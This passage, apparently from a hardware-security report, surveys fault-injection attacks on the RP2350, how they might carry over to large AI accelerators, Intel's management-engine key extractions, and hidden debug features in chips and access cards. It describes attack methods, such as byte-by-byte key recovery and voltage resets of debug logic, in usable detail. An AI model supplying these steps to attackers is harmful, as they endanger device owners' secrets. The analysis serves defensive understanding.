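Most of the RP2350 prices come from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). Keysight sells equipment for testing chips against such attacks, so it has some interest in making them look easy, but its figures agree with other reports. The $33 figure is for a homemade tool described in *Matthias Kesenheimer's PicoGlitcher Turns a Raspberry Pi Pico Into a Python-Powered Fault Injector*. Most of the information about the preparation needed for the RP2350 attacks comes from Muench, Cullen and colleagues' *USENIX WOOT'25 Artifact Appendix* (2025).

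Future attackers may not need equipment as expensive as Plin's. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser-based processor hacking* gives prices of up to $150,000 for a commercial laser station, about $10,000 for cheaper ones that still work, and $500 for a planned open-source design. Courdesses had already attacked the first RP2350 with a homemade laser. A cheap laser may not be precise enough to hit two spots 1.7 micrometers apart, and Plin also needed a sensitive infrared camera to find them. Once someone publishes the spots' locations, though, later attackers won't need the camera.

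Keysight points out that the two voltage attacks could also fit on a modchip, a small circuit that someone solders into a product to inject the fault automatically. Modchips typically cost under $100. For an owner who wants to open thousands of devices and keep them open after every restart, this is a more serious threat than an expensive laser. (Cullen's version needed changes to the chip itself, so an installer would have to do more than solder a few wires.)

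The threat from an attack that takes a day or more per chip depends mainly on whether every chip holds the same secret. IOActive considers products with a shared secret much more exposed to its ion beam, because one successful attack is enough. If each chip has its own secret, opening 10,000 chips at one or two days each would take one machine 27 to 55 years.

### Large accelerators

None of these experiments used a large AI accelerator, so how well the results carry over is a matter of judgment. The basic weakness clearly carries over, because an accelerator also has to read its fuses, copy the values and apply them. The circuits that do this may be no bigger than a microcontroller. Researchers have also used a voltage fault against Intel hardware, so the method isn't limited to chips that cost about a dollar.

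The attacker's search would be harder on an accelerator. Raspberry Pi (2024) gives the RP2350's area as 5.3 square millimeters, and a die of 8 square centimeters is about 150 times larger. Photon imaging narrows the search before the laser starts, but Plin had a public description of the register and could run a program that flipped the target bits on command. An accelerator's root of trust normally runs only its maker's signed code, so the attacker would have no useful images to compare without a development chip or a way to trigger the right activity from outside.

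Smaller transistors are another obstacle. IOActive's results are for fuse memory made on a 40-nanometer process, which is several generations older than the process used for a current accelerator. An infrared laser spot can't shrink much below a micrometer, so on a newer chip the same spot covers many more cells. A pulse might change the right bit and a dozen others. That makes precise attacks much harder, although it doesn't stop an attacker who only needs to make the chip skip a check.

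Voltage faults may also be harder, because a large processor has many capacitors that smooth out brief dips in its supply. But the root of trust or the fuse memory may have a separate supply, as the RP2350's fuse memory does, and then the size of the rest of the chip matters less.

Practicing on accelerators is also expensive. A researcher can ruin a hundred RP2350s for about $110, but if an accelerator costs $30,000, ruining ten costs $300,000, more than the price of Plin's equipment. This would stop a hobbyist, but not a company or a government that already owns thousands of accelerators.

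I expect the cheap attacks to carry over to accelerators less often than the expensive ones, but someone would have to test an accelerator to find out, and it would be unwise to rely on its size as a defense. A maker could run this test more easily than an outsider because it has the chip's layout and can run its own code on the root of trust.

### What the defenses leave open

Extending redundancy to the point of use, as Plin recommends, is probably the most valuable change. OpenTitan already sends its access permissions over four wires, with most patterns invalid. This would help against the most common result in Plin's experiment, where a pulse cleared the whole register, because four 0s are invalid and the receiving block stays closed. But if the gate that the wires ultimately control, such as one that connects a scan chain, has a single control signal, the attacker can aim there. Designers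 can duplicate that gate too and put the copies far apart, so that one laser spot can't cover both.

An attacker may still manage several faults in a row. Hextree's attack needed two and worked fairly reliably. After the challenge, Raspberry Pi lowered its estimates of how hard multiple faults are, how much laser attacks cost and how well its own glitch detectors work.

IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures* explains that each detector compares two storage cells that should always agree, and raises an alarm if a disturbance changes only one. The detectors are off by default. Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350’s security features* (2025) recommends turning them on with a fuse, so that they start before the software does, but a detector that depends on a fuse can't protect the reading of that fuse. Adding more detectors would leave fewer gaps for a local pulse.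 Making them more sensitive would risk more false alarms, and in a data center a false alarm could restart an expensive processor in the middle of a job.

Another common defense is to add random delays to the boot code so that the attacker doesn't know when to inject the fault. On the RP2350, Hextree found that an attacker could measure these delays from outside the chip. Raspberry Pi now advises customers not to use them because they can make an attack easier to time.

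Many microcontrollers let anyone unlock the debug port but erase their flash first, so that an attacker who gets in finds no secrets. Schink and colleagues used a fault to stop the erasure, after which the chip opened the port as if the erasure had succeeded. The attack worked on chips from several manufacturers, often enough to threaten real products, though a failed attempt can destroy the data the attacker wants.

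A chip can defend against this by checking that the memory is blank before it opens the port, as OpenTitan does before RMA. The attacker then has to defeat the check as well. But erasure protects only against someone who goes through the unlock procedure. Plin never requested an unlock, so the same attack would not have triggered the erasure on a chip with this defense.

The same gap affects keys that depend on the chip's state. On OpenTitan, an official move to the RMA state makes the production keys unavailable. If a fault enabled debugging downstream of the recorded state, without changing it, the chip would still derive its production keys and its attestation would still match the factory certificate.

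## Intel's debug unlock and the loss of its root keys

Mark Ermolov and colleagues at Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, used the debug unlock on Intel processors to obtain the production keys. They unlocked the chip, altered its hardware settings and then made it return to its locked state. The chip then released its production keys with the altered settings still in place.

Intel's is the most fully documented failure of a manufacturer's debug path in a mainstream processor, because both the company and the researchers have published technical accounts. The researchers' main account is Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key*. Intel has issued two technical papers and a series of bulletins.

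The keys belong to Intel's Converged Security and Management Engine, a small processor with roughly the power of a 1990s PC. It sits in the chipset or, on low-power models, in the same chip as the main processor. The management engine checks other firmware when the computer starts, can hold the keys to an encrypted disk, and controls access to debugging.

### Two layers around the keys

According to a technical paper from Intel (2020), a secure facility generates a random 256-bit chipset key for each chip, encrypts it and sends it to the factory, which burns the encrypted key into the chip's fuses. The EPID private key, which is used for attestation, goes through the same process. The facility encrypts both keys with the fuse encryption key, a 128-bit hardware-generated key shared by a whole family of chips. Someone who takes a chip apart and reads the fuses under an electron microscope therefore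 gets only encrypted keys.

Each time the management engine starts, its boot code in read-only memory fetches the encrypted keys, decrypts them and locks the fuses until the next reset. Later firmware receives only keys derived from the chipset key. In simplified form,

working key = HMAC(chipset key, fixed label, firmware security version)

When Intel repairs a serious firmware flaw, it can raise the version number. The new firmware then gets working keys that the old firmware never had, so keys stolen through the old flaw stop being useful. This works only while the chipset key is secret. Anyone who has that key can calculate the working keys for every version, including versions Intel hasn't released.

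### Green, orange and red

Intel labels its debug levels by color, and a block called the DFX aggregator signals the current level to the rest of the chip. The table is based on a second technical paper from Intel (2020).

| Level | Who has to authorize it | Management engine's debug interface | Production keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green (locked) | Nobody | Closed | Available |
| Orange | The computer's manufacturer | Closed, except on Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake | Blocked |
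| Red | Intel | Open | Blocked |
| Delayed authentication | Nobody, but the user has to consent | Closed | Blocked |

Orange lets a computer maker debug the parts of the chip the maker can customize, and Red lets Intel debug everything. To reach either level, an engineer puts a signed token for that chip in the computer's flash memory. The management engine's firmware checks the signature and sends the boot code a request to change the level. Each block must then erase its secrets before it opens its debug interface.

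The fuse controller, the circuit that reads out the fuses, adds a second protection by releasing the chipset key and the attestation key only at the green level. At any other level it supplies a 128-bit debug key, which is also different on every chip. The management engine still runs with the debug key, but it can't decrypt what it stored while the chip was locked, and the chip can't pass as a normal one in remote attestation. Intel says it meant to keep the secrets even from authorized staff at Intel and the computer makers.

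OpenTitan's state-bound keys have the same purpose, but OpenTitan burns the change of state into fuses, while Intel's level is a live signal that returns to green after a full power-off. Intel's design is safe only if the power-off also undoes every change made while the chip was open, and there is no other way back to green.

The substitute key was also flawed. In delayed authentication mode, which prepares a chip for debugging before anyone presents a token, the boot code used a block of zeros in place of the encrypted chipset key and decrypted it with an all-zero key. Every chip of the same generation therefore got the same chipset key, which an attacker could calculate after learning one constant from the boot code. This could let the attacker load their own firmware into the management engine, though it didn't expose the real keys. Intel fixed the flaw with firmware that derives the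 substitute keys from each chip's own debug key.

### From a firmware bug to red unlock

In November 2017 Intel released a critical update for eight flaws in the management engine's firmware. According to eWeek, Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy had reported them. Intel's advisory, INTEL-SA-00086, lists several buffer overflows in the firmware version for low-power chips. These overflows let an attacker with local access run arbitrary code in the management engine. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Intel security update* (2017) lists Apollo Lake, a line of inexpensive processors for small computers and embedded devices, among the affected products.

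This firmware checks the debug tokens, so an attacker who controls it can presumably request the red unlock without one. Intel confirmed in later bulletins that the researchers used flaws dating back to 2017 to reach the state it calls "Red Unlocked". In that state, they could control the chip with a JTAG tool connected through its USB debug interface.

The 2017 flaws don't explain how the researchers unlocked Gemini Lake, a newer line that Intel's 2020 tables list as unaffected by those flaws. The delayed authentication flaw is a more likely route, because the same tables list Gemini Lake as vulnerable to it.

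Red unlock on Apollo Lake gave the researchers access to Intel's microcode, the small built-in programs that carry out a processor's more complicated instructions. They copied it from Goldmont, the core design used in Apollo Lake, worked out what most of it does and published the results. *Analyzing and Exploiting Branch Mispredictions in Microcode* (2025) uses Goldmont as a guide to newer chips because, to its authors' knowledge, it is the only Intel design with publicly available microcode. The evidence that the newer chips resemble Goldmont is indirect. For example, one rotate instruction takes 18 internal steps on Goldmont and 18 or 19 on the next three efficiency cores, but 10 or 11 on Intel's performance cores.

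At this stage the researchers had full control of the chip and could read Intel's code, but they still didn't have the chipset key, because the substitute key was working as Intel had designed it to.

### Back to green with the changes in place

The researchers used the next flaw, CVE-2021-0146, to get past the substitute key. The aggregator should hold an unlocked level until someone turns the power off completely, but at red a debug tool can control the chip's own voltage regulators. The researchers programmed one regulator to disturb the aggregator, which reset it, and then used details of the aggregator's internal design to make it signal green.

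The hardware changes that the researchers had made in the red state survived. These could include changes to the rules about which blocks may read which others. The fuse controller received a green signal and released the production keys as usual, but the researchers had altered the chip so that they could see the keys.

This voltage fault attack needed no laboratory, external power supply or soldering, because the unlocked chip itself provided the means to change the voltage. A designer who considers fault injection and debug access separately could easily miss this combination.

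The first demonstration recorded the keys as they crossed an internal bus, using a feature Intel built in for observing signals inside the chip. Gemini Lake disables that feature in hardware when the chip is locked, so the researchers instead read the keys from the block that fetches them, in the short time before the boot code cleared it. Intel (2021) credits two of its own employees, Chandni Bhowmik and Ilya Wagner, with developing a proof of concept on Gemini Lake, so Positive Technologies is not the only source for the finding.

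Intel rated the flaw 7.1 out of 10 and released firmware updates. Debian's *CVE-2021-0146* explains that the operating system can't deliver these updates because the fix has to be in place before the processor has fully started. They have to come from the circuit board's manufacturer, which is a slow route for embedded devices. Help Net Security's *Intel chip flaw could enable attacks on laptops, cars, medical devices (CVE-2021-0146)* reported that car makers used one affected processor series in more than 30 models.

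An earlier hardware flaw, CVE-2019-0090, could also expose the same keys. For several hundred microseconds after the management engine starts, the circuit that protects its memory is off, and certain other blocks can read or change that memory. Positive Technologies used this to copy the boot code from a Cannon Lake computer, but the timing was too unreliable to demonstrate key theft. The flaw affects many ordinary desktop and server platforms, including the Skylake and Coffee Lake generations. Intel has turned the protection on by default since Ice Lake.

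Both routes lead only to the encrypted keys, so the second layer was still intact.

### The SGX keys

On August 26, 2024, Ermolov announced that he had extracted the root provisioning key of Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) from a processor. SGX keeps a program's data in a protected region of memory that even the operating system can't read. Ermolov said that the root sealing key was also compromised and that the two keys together form the root of trust for SGX.

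Intel (2024) replied three days later that the route to red existed only on Apollo Lake, Gemini Lake, Gemini Lake Refresh and Denverton, a line of low-power server chips. Of these, only the two Gemini Lake lines support SGX. Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), a newer technology that protects whole virtual machines, was unaffected. Intel also said that the extracted key was still encrypted, and that breaking the encryption would compromise only the computer the key came from.

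Outside commentators mostly agreed. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* described the result as having little practical significance, and Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* concluded that the keys were unusable and that no remedial action was needed. That assessment was reasonable in 2024, but it depended on nobody finding the key that encrypted them.

### Guessing a key one byte at a time

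In March 2025 Positive Technologies reported that it had extracted the fuse encryption key, the key that protects the management engine's own secrets.

The management engine keeps this key in a hardware block with numbered slots. Firmware can make the block use the key in slot 1, but no command lets firmware read it. To use a key, the block copies it into the registers of an encryption circuit. Firmware can't read those registers either, but it can write to them, because it sometimes needs to load its own keys. It can overwrite a single byte without changing the rest of the key.

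Suppose an attacker controls the firmware and the circuit holds an unknown 16-byte key. The attacker has the circuit encrypt a known message and records the result. He then overwrites the first byte of the key with 0 and encrypts the same message again. If the result is different, he tries 1, then 2, and so on up to 255. When he reaches the original byte, the original result comes back, because the other 15 bytes haven't changed. He leaves that byte in place and moves on to the second.

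Each byte takes at most 256 tries, so the whole key takes at most

16 × 256 = 4,096

tries. Without the ability to overwrite part of the key, he would have to get all 16 bytes right at once, and the number of possibilities would be 256^16 = 2^128. The partial overwrite means that the possibilities for each byte add up instead of multiplying. The same thing happens with a password check that stops at the first wrong byte.

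The size of the piece an attacker can overwrite greatly affects how long the attack takes. The times below assume 100,000 tries a second, as in the earlier examples.

| Smallest piece he can overwrite | Most tries for a 128-bit key | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 byte | 16 × 2^8 = 4,096 | 0.04 seconds |
| 4 bytes | 4 × 2^32, about 17 billion | 2 days |
| 8 bytes | 2 × 2^64, about 3.7 × 10^19 | 12 million years |
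| The whole key | 2^128, about 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^26 years |

Intel's encryption circuits accept single bytes, but its hashing circuit accepts only four bytes at a time, a limit that would have slowed the attack but not prevented it.

A slot can be in secure mode, which keeps the firmware from partly overwriting its key, but the boot code loads the fuse encryption key without this mode. Intel had described this in its 2020 paper on the memory flaw and gave two reasons. First, the slots can't hold the EPID attestation key, which is of a different type, so the boot code has to decrypt it into ordinary memory. Second, the management engine also needs to read a value calculated from the chipset key.

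Positive Technologies answers that the encryption circuits let firmware read their results even in secure mode, and that only the hashing circuit prevents this. If so, the first reason was mistaken, and Intel could have protected the fuse encryption key without any drawback. The second reason seems stronger, but it concerns the chipset key and doesn't justify leaving the fuse encryption key exposed. The researchers suspect that Intel used another company's encryption circuits and that its firmware developers misunderstood them, though they admit this is speculation.

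The researchers published the fuse encryption keys for both Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake. One chip of each generation was enough to extract its key, so nobody has to repeat the extraction. An attacker still has to get the encrypted keys out of each computer he wants to compromise, so the published keys alone don't allow a remote attack. But they remove the protection that encryption was meant to provide against someone reading the fuses under a microscope.

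### The wrapping key

On March 31, 2026, Ermolov announced that he had extracted the Global Wrapping Key from a Gemini Lake computer. Intel (2026) explains that this key decrypts the device-specific SGX key, so Intel's 2024 argument that the stolen keys were still encrypted no longer holds for these chips. The company's bulletin otherwise repeats the earlier reply and says that the problem affects only Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh and that TDX is still unaffected.

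Intel also added the finding to an advisory it had first published for another debug flaw (Intel, 2022). It lists the new problem as CVE-2026-20709, "Use of Default Cryptographic Key", and rates its severity 6.6 out of 10, or 5.8 on a newer scale. Intel offers guidance but no additional mitigations for these chips.

A remote party that relies on SGX checks a chip using Intel's certification service. Intel updated that service to refer to the advisory, and a notice on Intel's forum describes the changes for one of the two affected processor versions as informational. Each remote party presumably has to decide whether to keep trusting the chip.

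LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) reported in October that Xeon 7 will be the last Intel processor to include SGX. Intel says it is dropping SGX to suit the way cloud companies use its chips, so the decision isn't evidence that the attacks worried Intel.

### Intel's reply and what an update can repair

In its fullest answer, *Fuse Encryption Key* (2025), Intel says that the researchers reported the underlying flaws between 2017 and 2021 and that it has mitigated all of them. The researchers had physical access to their test computers, which lacked the latest firmware and two protections that the computer manufacturer should have turned on. One prevents changes to the table that controls write access to each part of the flash memory. The other, hardware-enforced Firmware Version Control, makes the chip reject older firmware.

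Positive Technologies had also claimed a new way to reach the keys on Apollo Lake without chaining the older flaws. Intel replied that the manufacturer of the computer involved hadn't completed the final manufacturing step, and that this attack also needed physical access. Intel says a computer is not susceptible if it has all the updates and its manufacturer completed all the recommended steps. Owners can check the configuration with CHIPSEC, an open-source tool from Intel.

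Positive Technologies said in a press release that Intel rejected the report and refused to act. The two accounts are compatible, since Intel thought it had already fixed what it could. Positive Technologies also used the release to advertise its security products, so it had some interest in making the danger sound large.

Intel is right about much of this. A thief who steals an up-to-date, correctly configured Apollo Lake laptop would first need a new way to put the chip into its red unlock state. But several of the weaknesses are in parts of the chip that updates cannot change.

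| Weakness | What firmware can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| The 2017 bugs | Fix them | Stop someone from reinstalling the old firmware, unless the hardware rejects it |
| Memory protection off at startup | Block the known routes to that memory | Change the boot code |
| Voltage reset of the aggregator | Make red harder to reach | Redesign the power circuit |
| Fuse encryption key open to overwriting | Make it harder to run code in the management engine | Change the encryption circuits or the boot code |
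| Keys that someone has already extracted | Nothing | Burn new keys into the fuses |

The first row matters because an attacker who can write to the flash memory can replace the repaired firmware with an old version and use the 2017 bugs again. Firmware Version Control appears to be Intel's newer name for the protection it called hardware-based anti-rollback in its 2020 papers. According to those papers, the Skylake and Kaby Lake chipsets, the C620 server chipsets and the ordinary version of Denverton don't support it. Yet in the 2025 bulletin Intel lists these products as potentially affected and advises their owners to make sure that the protection is on, which they seem unable to do. Denverton is also one of the four lines on which Intel says that red was reachable.

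Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake support it, but the computer maker had to enable it in the factory. If the maker skipped this step, the owner probably can't enable it later.

The attack's reliance on unfinished manufacturing steps should reassure the owner of a correctly configured computer who worries that a thief could read his disk, but it does little to limit the harm from losing a shared key. All Apollo Lake chips use the same fuse encryption key, so the researchers needed only one badly configured computer to obtain it. An owner who wants to extract the secrets of his own chip can also choose which computer to buy, and he already has physical access to it.

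A chip that someone has already unlocked can't be repaired. If attestation keys leak through a firmware flaw, Intel can normally issue new ones over the internet, encrypted so that only the repaired firmware can read them. In its 2020 paper, Intel concedes that this can't be done securely if an attacker has compromised the boot code. The same must be true if the attacker has the chipset key, because the key that protects the delivery is derived from the chipset key. Someone who buys a used computer and installs every update can't tell whether a previous owner copied the chipset key.

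A stronger point in Intel's favor is that it no longer makes these chips, although many are still used in cars and other embedded systems. Positive Technologies maintains that newer chips store the fuse encryption key in the same flawed way, and that the flaw would become critical if someone found a new way to run code in the management engine. The company demonstrated the extraction only on Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake, so its claim about newer chips is plausible but unproven.

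### The debug launch module

Positive Technologies also accuses Intel of having its own access to the keys. Before any other firmware runs, the boot code normally clears and locks the block that fetches the keys from the fuses. The researchers say that it leaves the block open only when it starts the Intel Debug Launch Module, which can then read the keys. Intel doesn't include this module in the firmware it distributes to computer makers, and the researchers believe that Intel's engineers use it to diagnose hardware failures.

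They call it "a real backdoor" and believe Intel's engineers could extract the keys from any Intel platform with local access, and possibly remotely through a firmware update. They therefore advise against storing disk-encryption keys, such as those for Microsoft's BitLocker, in the management engine.

The researchers say they have never found the module itself and haven't studied all its capabilities. The boot code can show what the module could access, but not what it does or whether Intel has ever run it on a customer's computer. The idea that it could be used remotely is a further guess.

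The accusation also conflicts with Intel's statement that its design keeps these secrets from its own authorized staff, unless the module runs only after the chip has left the green state. In that case, the open block would contain the substitute key. If the module can run in the green state, encrypting the keys would do little to protect them from Intel, because Intel's own facility encrypted them.

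Intel's 2025 and 2026 bulletins don't mention the module. "Backdoor" implies an intention that the evidence doesn't establish, but customers can't rule out this kind of access. An outside laboratory could probably settle the question by running the module on a locked chip to see which key it receives, if Intel provided a copy.

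## Undocumented debug features and leaked service tools

Positive Technologies called Intel's debug launch module a backdoor without finding a copy of it. In several other cases, researchers have found a hidden feature, used it and published how it works, but people have still argued about whether to call it a backdoor.

In these cases, people gained access without having to defeat a well-designed lock. The manufacturer had either built in access without telling its customers, or made tools or special units for its own engineers and repairers and then lost control of them.

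### The hidden key in the ProASIC3

An FPGA is a chip whose logic the customer configures after buying it. Many FPGAs load their configuration, which can be a valuable design, from a separate memory where a competitor might copy it. The ProASIC3 keeps its configuration in flash memory on the chip. Actel designed the chip in 2002 and launched it in 2005, according to eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*, and Microsemi later bought Actel. Actel told customers that the chip had no circuit for reading the configuration back, so nobody could do so "via JTAG or any other method".

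Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs, a London company, reported finding an undocumented way into a chip in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (2012).

The researchers started with Actel's design software, which writes scripts for programming the chip. The scripts give the JTAG commands as bare numbers but use meaningful variable names, so the researchers could work out what the ordinary commands did. An unused JTAG command normally selects a one-bit register, so a longer register suggests that the command does something. The researchers tried the remaining commands and found many that selected longer registers. Some of these registers held values that they couldn't change and that differed on every chip, which meant that the factory had written and locked them.

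A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it handles, and an attacker can use this to test guesses at a key. When the researchers measured the chip during each unknown command, one turned out to expect a 128-bit key. The chip protected this key against power measurements as strongly as it protected the customer's own passkey. With ordinary laboratory equipment, they estimated, a guess would produce a visible difference only if 32 consecutive bits were right. At 15 seconds a guess, that takes

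2^32 × 15 seconds ≈ 2,000 years

The researchers' own, more sensitive method took about a day. Quo Vadis Labs had patented it and wanted to sell it, so the researchers had a reason to make the result sound as dramatic as possible.

The key unlocked the readback that Actel had said didn't exist and let the researchers rewrite protected memory, including values the factory had locked. By combining it with other hidden functions, they recovered a design from an erased chip, because the flash cells still held faint traces of their old contents. A military customer could therefore not have relied on erasing the chips to protect designs in captured equipment.

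In a reply reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012), the researchers said the key was the same in every ProASIC3 and in three related product families. A day's work on one chip was therefore enough to unlock all of them.

### The argument over the word

Microsemi answered that the chip had "no designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security", as Evertiq's *Microsemi refutes researcher claims* (2012) reported. The company said that it had an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis, but that this was disabled in all shipped chips and could be opened on a customer-programmed chip only with the customer's passcode. The researchers replied that the passcode protected it only if the customer also programmed a special fuse, and that Microsemi didn't tell customers about the fuse.

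Skorobogatov says in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that Microsemi later reviewed the findings with the researchers and confirmed that they had found the factory test interface.

Skorobogatov and Woods call a hidden function a backdoor if it gives access to the customer's design when such access is supposed to be impossible. By their definition, the readback is a backdoor, but the chip's other undocumented commands are not. Skorobogatov and Woods also say the readback was deliberate, citing traces of it in Actel's design software. The traces are good evidence of that, but factory test interfaces are also built deliberately, so they don't rule out that the readback was built for testing.

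Robert Graham, a security researcher, argued in Errata Security's *Bogus story* (2012) that the reported backdoor in the ProASIC3 was probably a debugging feature with a key to keep outsiders away, and that whether to call this a security measure or a backdoor was "open to interpretation". He also attacked the publicity. The researchers had described the ProASIC3 as an American military chip made in China, and newspapers concluded that China had planted the backdoor. Skorobogatov, one of the researchers, denies having said so, and no evidence pointed to China.

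In a second post, Errata Security's *Chinese/military backdoor* (2012), Graham also criticized Microsemi for a statement that ignored the main problem, which was that the researchers had read back the configuration after the maker had assured customers that no mode of the chip allowed it. This seems the fairest criticism because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A customer who chose the chip for that assurance was misled even if the circuit was only ever meant for testing.

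Removing the hidden key wouldn't have made the chip safe, because the researchers could still extract the customer's AES key in a hundredth of a second. They could also guess the design a few bits at a time, using a function that checks whether the chip's contents match a given file. That method took a week and 50 chips.

### Apple's unlisted registers

To use the ProASIC3's key, an attacker has to reach the chip's JTAG port, which on most products means holding the device. In Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against iPhones, attackers used a hidden hardware feature over the internet. The Russian security company Kaspersky discovered the campaign and was one of its targets. Its researchers Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) call it the most sophisticated series of attacks they have seen. The attack began with an iMessage attachment that the victim didn't have to open, and it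 used four flaws that Apple didn't know about.

The attackers used the hardware feature late in the attack, when they could already change the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Recent iPhones have extra hardware protection for the most sensitive parts of that memory, such as the tables that control what each program can access. The attackers wrote data, a destination address and a short check value into certain registers. The chip then wrote the data to that address, bypassing the protection. The attack code supported five generations of Apple chips.

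Larin and colleagues couldn't find these registers in Apple's device lists, firmware or published source code. The registers' addresses were close to those of the graphics coprocessor, which crashed when the researchers tried to use the registers. One register belonged to a block of standard Arm debugging registers. The M1 chip in Apple's Macs has the same feature, but the researchers saw nothing use it when they monitored a Mac. They guessed that Apple or its factory had meant the feature for debugging or testing, or had included it by mistake.

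The attackers' code calculated a 20-bit check value from the data, using a table that appeared nowhere else. Hector Martin, a hardware specialist, recognized the value as an error-correcting code two weeks after Kaspersky's team published, having taken it for a crude lock. Some memories store a few extra bits with each piece of data, calculated so that the hardware can detect and repair a flipped bit. These bits are part of the storage format, so any tool that writes directly to such a memory has to supply them too. Larin and colleagues concluded that the feature gives direct access to the chip's cache, the small, fast memory next to its processors.

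This makes a testing purpose more likely, but it doesn't explain how the attackers learned to use the feature. They could have learned by experiment, though they would have had to work out what each register did and the order in which to use them. Someone may also have leaked the information. Russia's security service accused Apple of helping American intelligence, which Apple denied.

Apple blocked the attack in iOS 16.6 by adding the registers to a list of restricted addresses that the kernel checks. A software update was enough because the attackers had to go through the operating system to reach the registers. The ProASIC3's key works directly through the chip's pins, so there is no software in between that the maker could update to block it.

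Other attackers later got the same technique. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits, one of which uses these registers. During 2025 Google saw the kit used first by a customer of a surveillance company, then by suspected Russian spies targeting Ukrainians, and finally by criminals in China stealing cryptocurrency. Kaspersky's *Coruna* (2026) found that the kit contains an updated version of the Triangulation code. According to Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026), two former employees of the US contractor L3Harris told TechCrunch that the company's hacking division had developed at least part of the kit.

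Google doesn't know how the kit changed hands. Apple had fixed the flaw by then, so the kit threatened only people who hadn't updated their phones. Leaving the registers out of the documentation had hidden them from customers and honest researchers, but not from attackers.

### One key for every Fudan card

MIFARE Classic cards, which NXP developed and other companies make in compatible versions, open doors in many hotels and offices. A common type divides its memory into 16 sectors, each with two keys that the building's operator can set. Researchers broke the card's encryption long ago, but in 2020 Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics released the FM11RF08S, a compatible card that resisted every known attack that used only the card.

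*MIFARE Classic* (Teuwen, 2024) describes how Philippe Teuwen, of the French security company Quarkslab, found a backdoor in a card by sending it a range of commands to see which it would answer. The card should have accepted two login commands, one for each of a sector's keys, but it responded to 16. Eight of these rejected both of the operator's keys, so they seemed to need a third.

Teuwen had just developed an attack that recovers a key if the operator has used it in several sectors. He guessed that the unknown key might be the same in every sector, ran the attack and had the key in two minutes. The key opened every FM11RF08S he could test. The attack succeeded despite Fudan's new defenses, which had protected operators' unique keys, because the hidden key was reused across sectors.

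The key lets anyone read the stored data, even in blocks that the operator has marked as unreadable. It also exposes the operator's keys indirectly, through another flaw. At each login the card sends an encrypted number, which is the same for the hidden command as for the ordinary one. An attacker who knows the hidden key can decrypt the number, then use it to test guesses at the operator's key. Teuwen recovered 32 different keys from one card in about 17 minutes, and the slowest arrangement he tried took 33 minutes. He found no way to write to the card with the hidden key.

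A dishonest distributor who handles the cards before the operator gets them could store 36 bytes about each blank card, and would later need only a moment's contact with the card to recover a key.

The older FM11RF08, on sale since at least 2007, has a similar hidden login with a different key. That key also works on some NXP cards made between 1998 and 2001 and on an old Infineon card. Quarkslab's *MIFARE Classic static encrypted nonce and backdoors* (2024) also describes a third key, for another Fudan card, and reports finding the FM11RF08 and FM11RF08S in hotels in the United States, Europe and India. Many buyers probably don't know who made the chip in their cards.

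Teuwen doesn't explain why three companies' cards shared a key. The early cards may descend from a common design that somebody copied or licensed with the key included. NXP's later cards still accept the hidden commands but only with the operator's keys, which would be consistent with NXP having removed a shared key left over from that design.

The hidden login on the FM11RF08S has a new key, so copying doesn't explain it as easily. Somebody working on that card must have known about the login and chosen to keep it in a product that Fudan advertised for its improved security. This is stronger evidence of a deliberate choice than anything in the ProASIC3 or Apple cases, although that person may have wanted the login only for testing.

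### The ESP32 commands

In March 2025 the Spanish security company Tarlogic announced that it had found a backdoor in the ESP32, an inexpensive Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chip from the Shanghai company Espressif. Espressif had sold more than a billion chips, so the news spread quickly. Tarlogic had found 29 undocumented commands, some of which could read and change the chip's memory or make it imitate another Bluetooth device.

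Within days, Tarlogic changed its description of the undocumented ESP32 commands from "backdoor" to "hidden feature". The commands travel over the internal connection between a product's main software and its Bluetooth controller, not by radio. On a typical ESP32 both run on the same chip, so software that can send the commands already controls the chip and gains little from them. Espressif said that the commands were for its own testing and that nobody could trigger them over Bluetooth or the internet, and it promised an update to remove access to them.

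Tarlogic was right to change the word. Some risk remains in products where a separate processor uses the ESP32 only as a radio, because malicious software on that processor could use the commands to take over the radio as well. The Triangulation attackers also needed a lot of control before they could use Apple's registers, but the registers then let them bypass a protection that had been stopping them. Most ESP32 products have no such protection.

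### Three service tools that got out

Sony's PlayStation Portable, a handheld games console from 2004, had a repair mode for units whose software no longer started. Technicians triggered it by inserting a special battery. Every PSP battery reported a serial number to the console, and if that number matched a reserved value, the boot code loaded software from the removable memory card instead of the internal flash. By 2007 hobbyists had learned how to give an ordinary battery that number and how to get their own software past the boot code's check. Owners could then repair dead consoles at home or install unauthorized software, including pirated games.

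Sony's boot code accepted a number that any battery could report. Recalling the genuine service batteries would not have helped, because owners could convert the battery already in their console. The boot code was in read-only memory, so Sony couldn't change it with an update and could only change the hardware of later models.

Qualcomm's phone processors have an emergency download mode for phones with damaged startup software. In this mode, the processor's boot code waits for a small program, called a programmer, to arrive over USB. The programmer then rewrites the phone's storage. The boot code runs a programmer only if the phone's maker has signed it, which is a much better check than Sony's. But phone makers have to give programmers to their repair centers, and many of the files ended up on the internet.

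In 2018 Roee Hay and Noam Hadad of Aleph Research reported that some leaked programmer files had commands for reading and writing memory. They used one to defeat secure boot on a Nokia phone. The boot code checked who had signed the programmer but could not check whether an authorized technician was using it. The programmers weren't tied to a single phone or to a fresh challenge, so the same file could work on every phone with the same processor and signing key.

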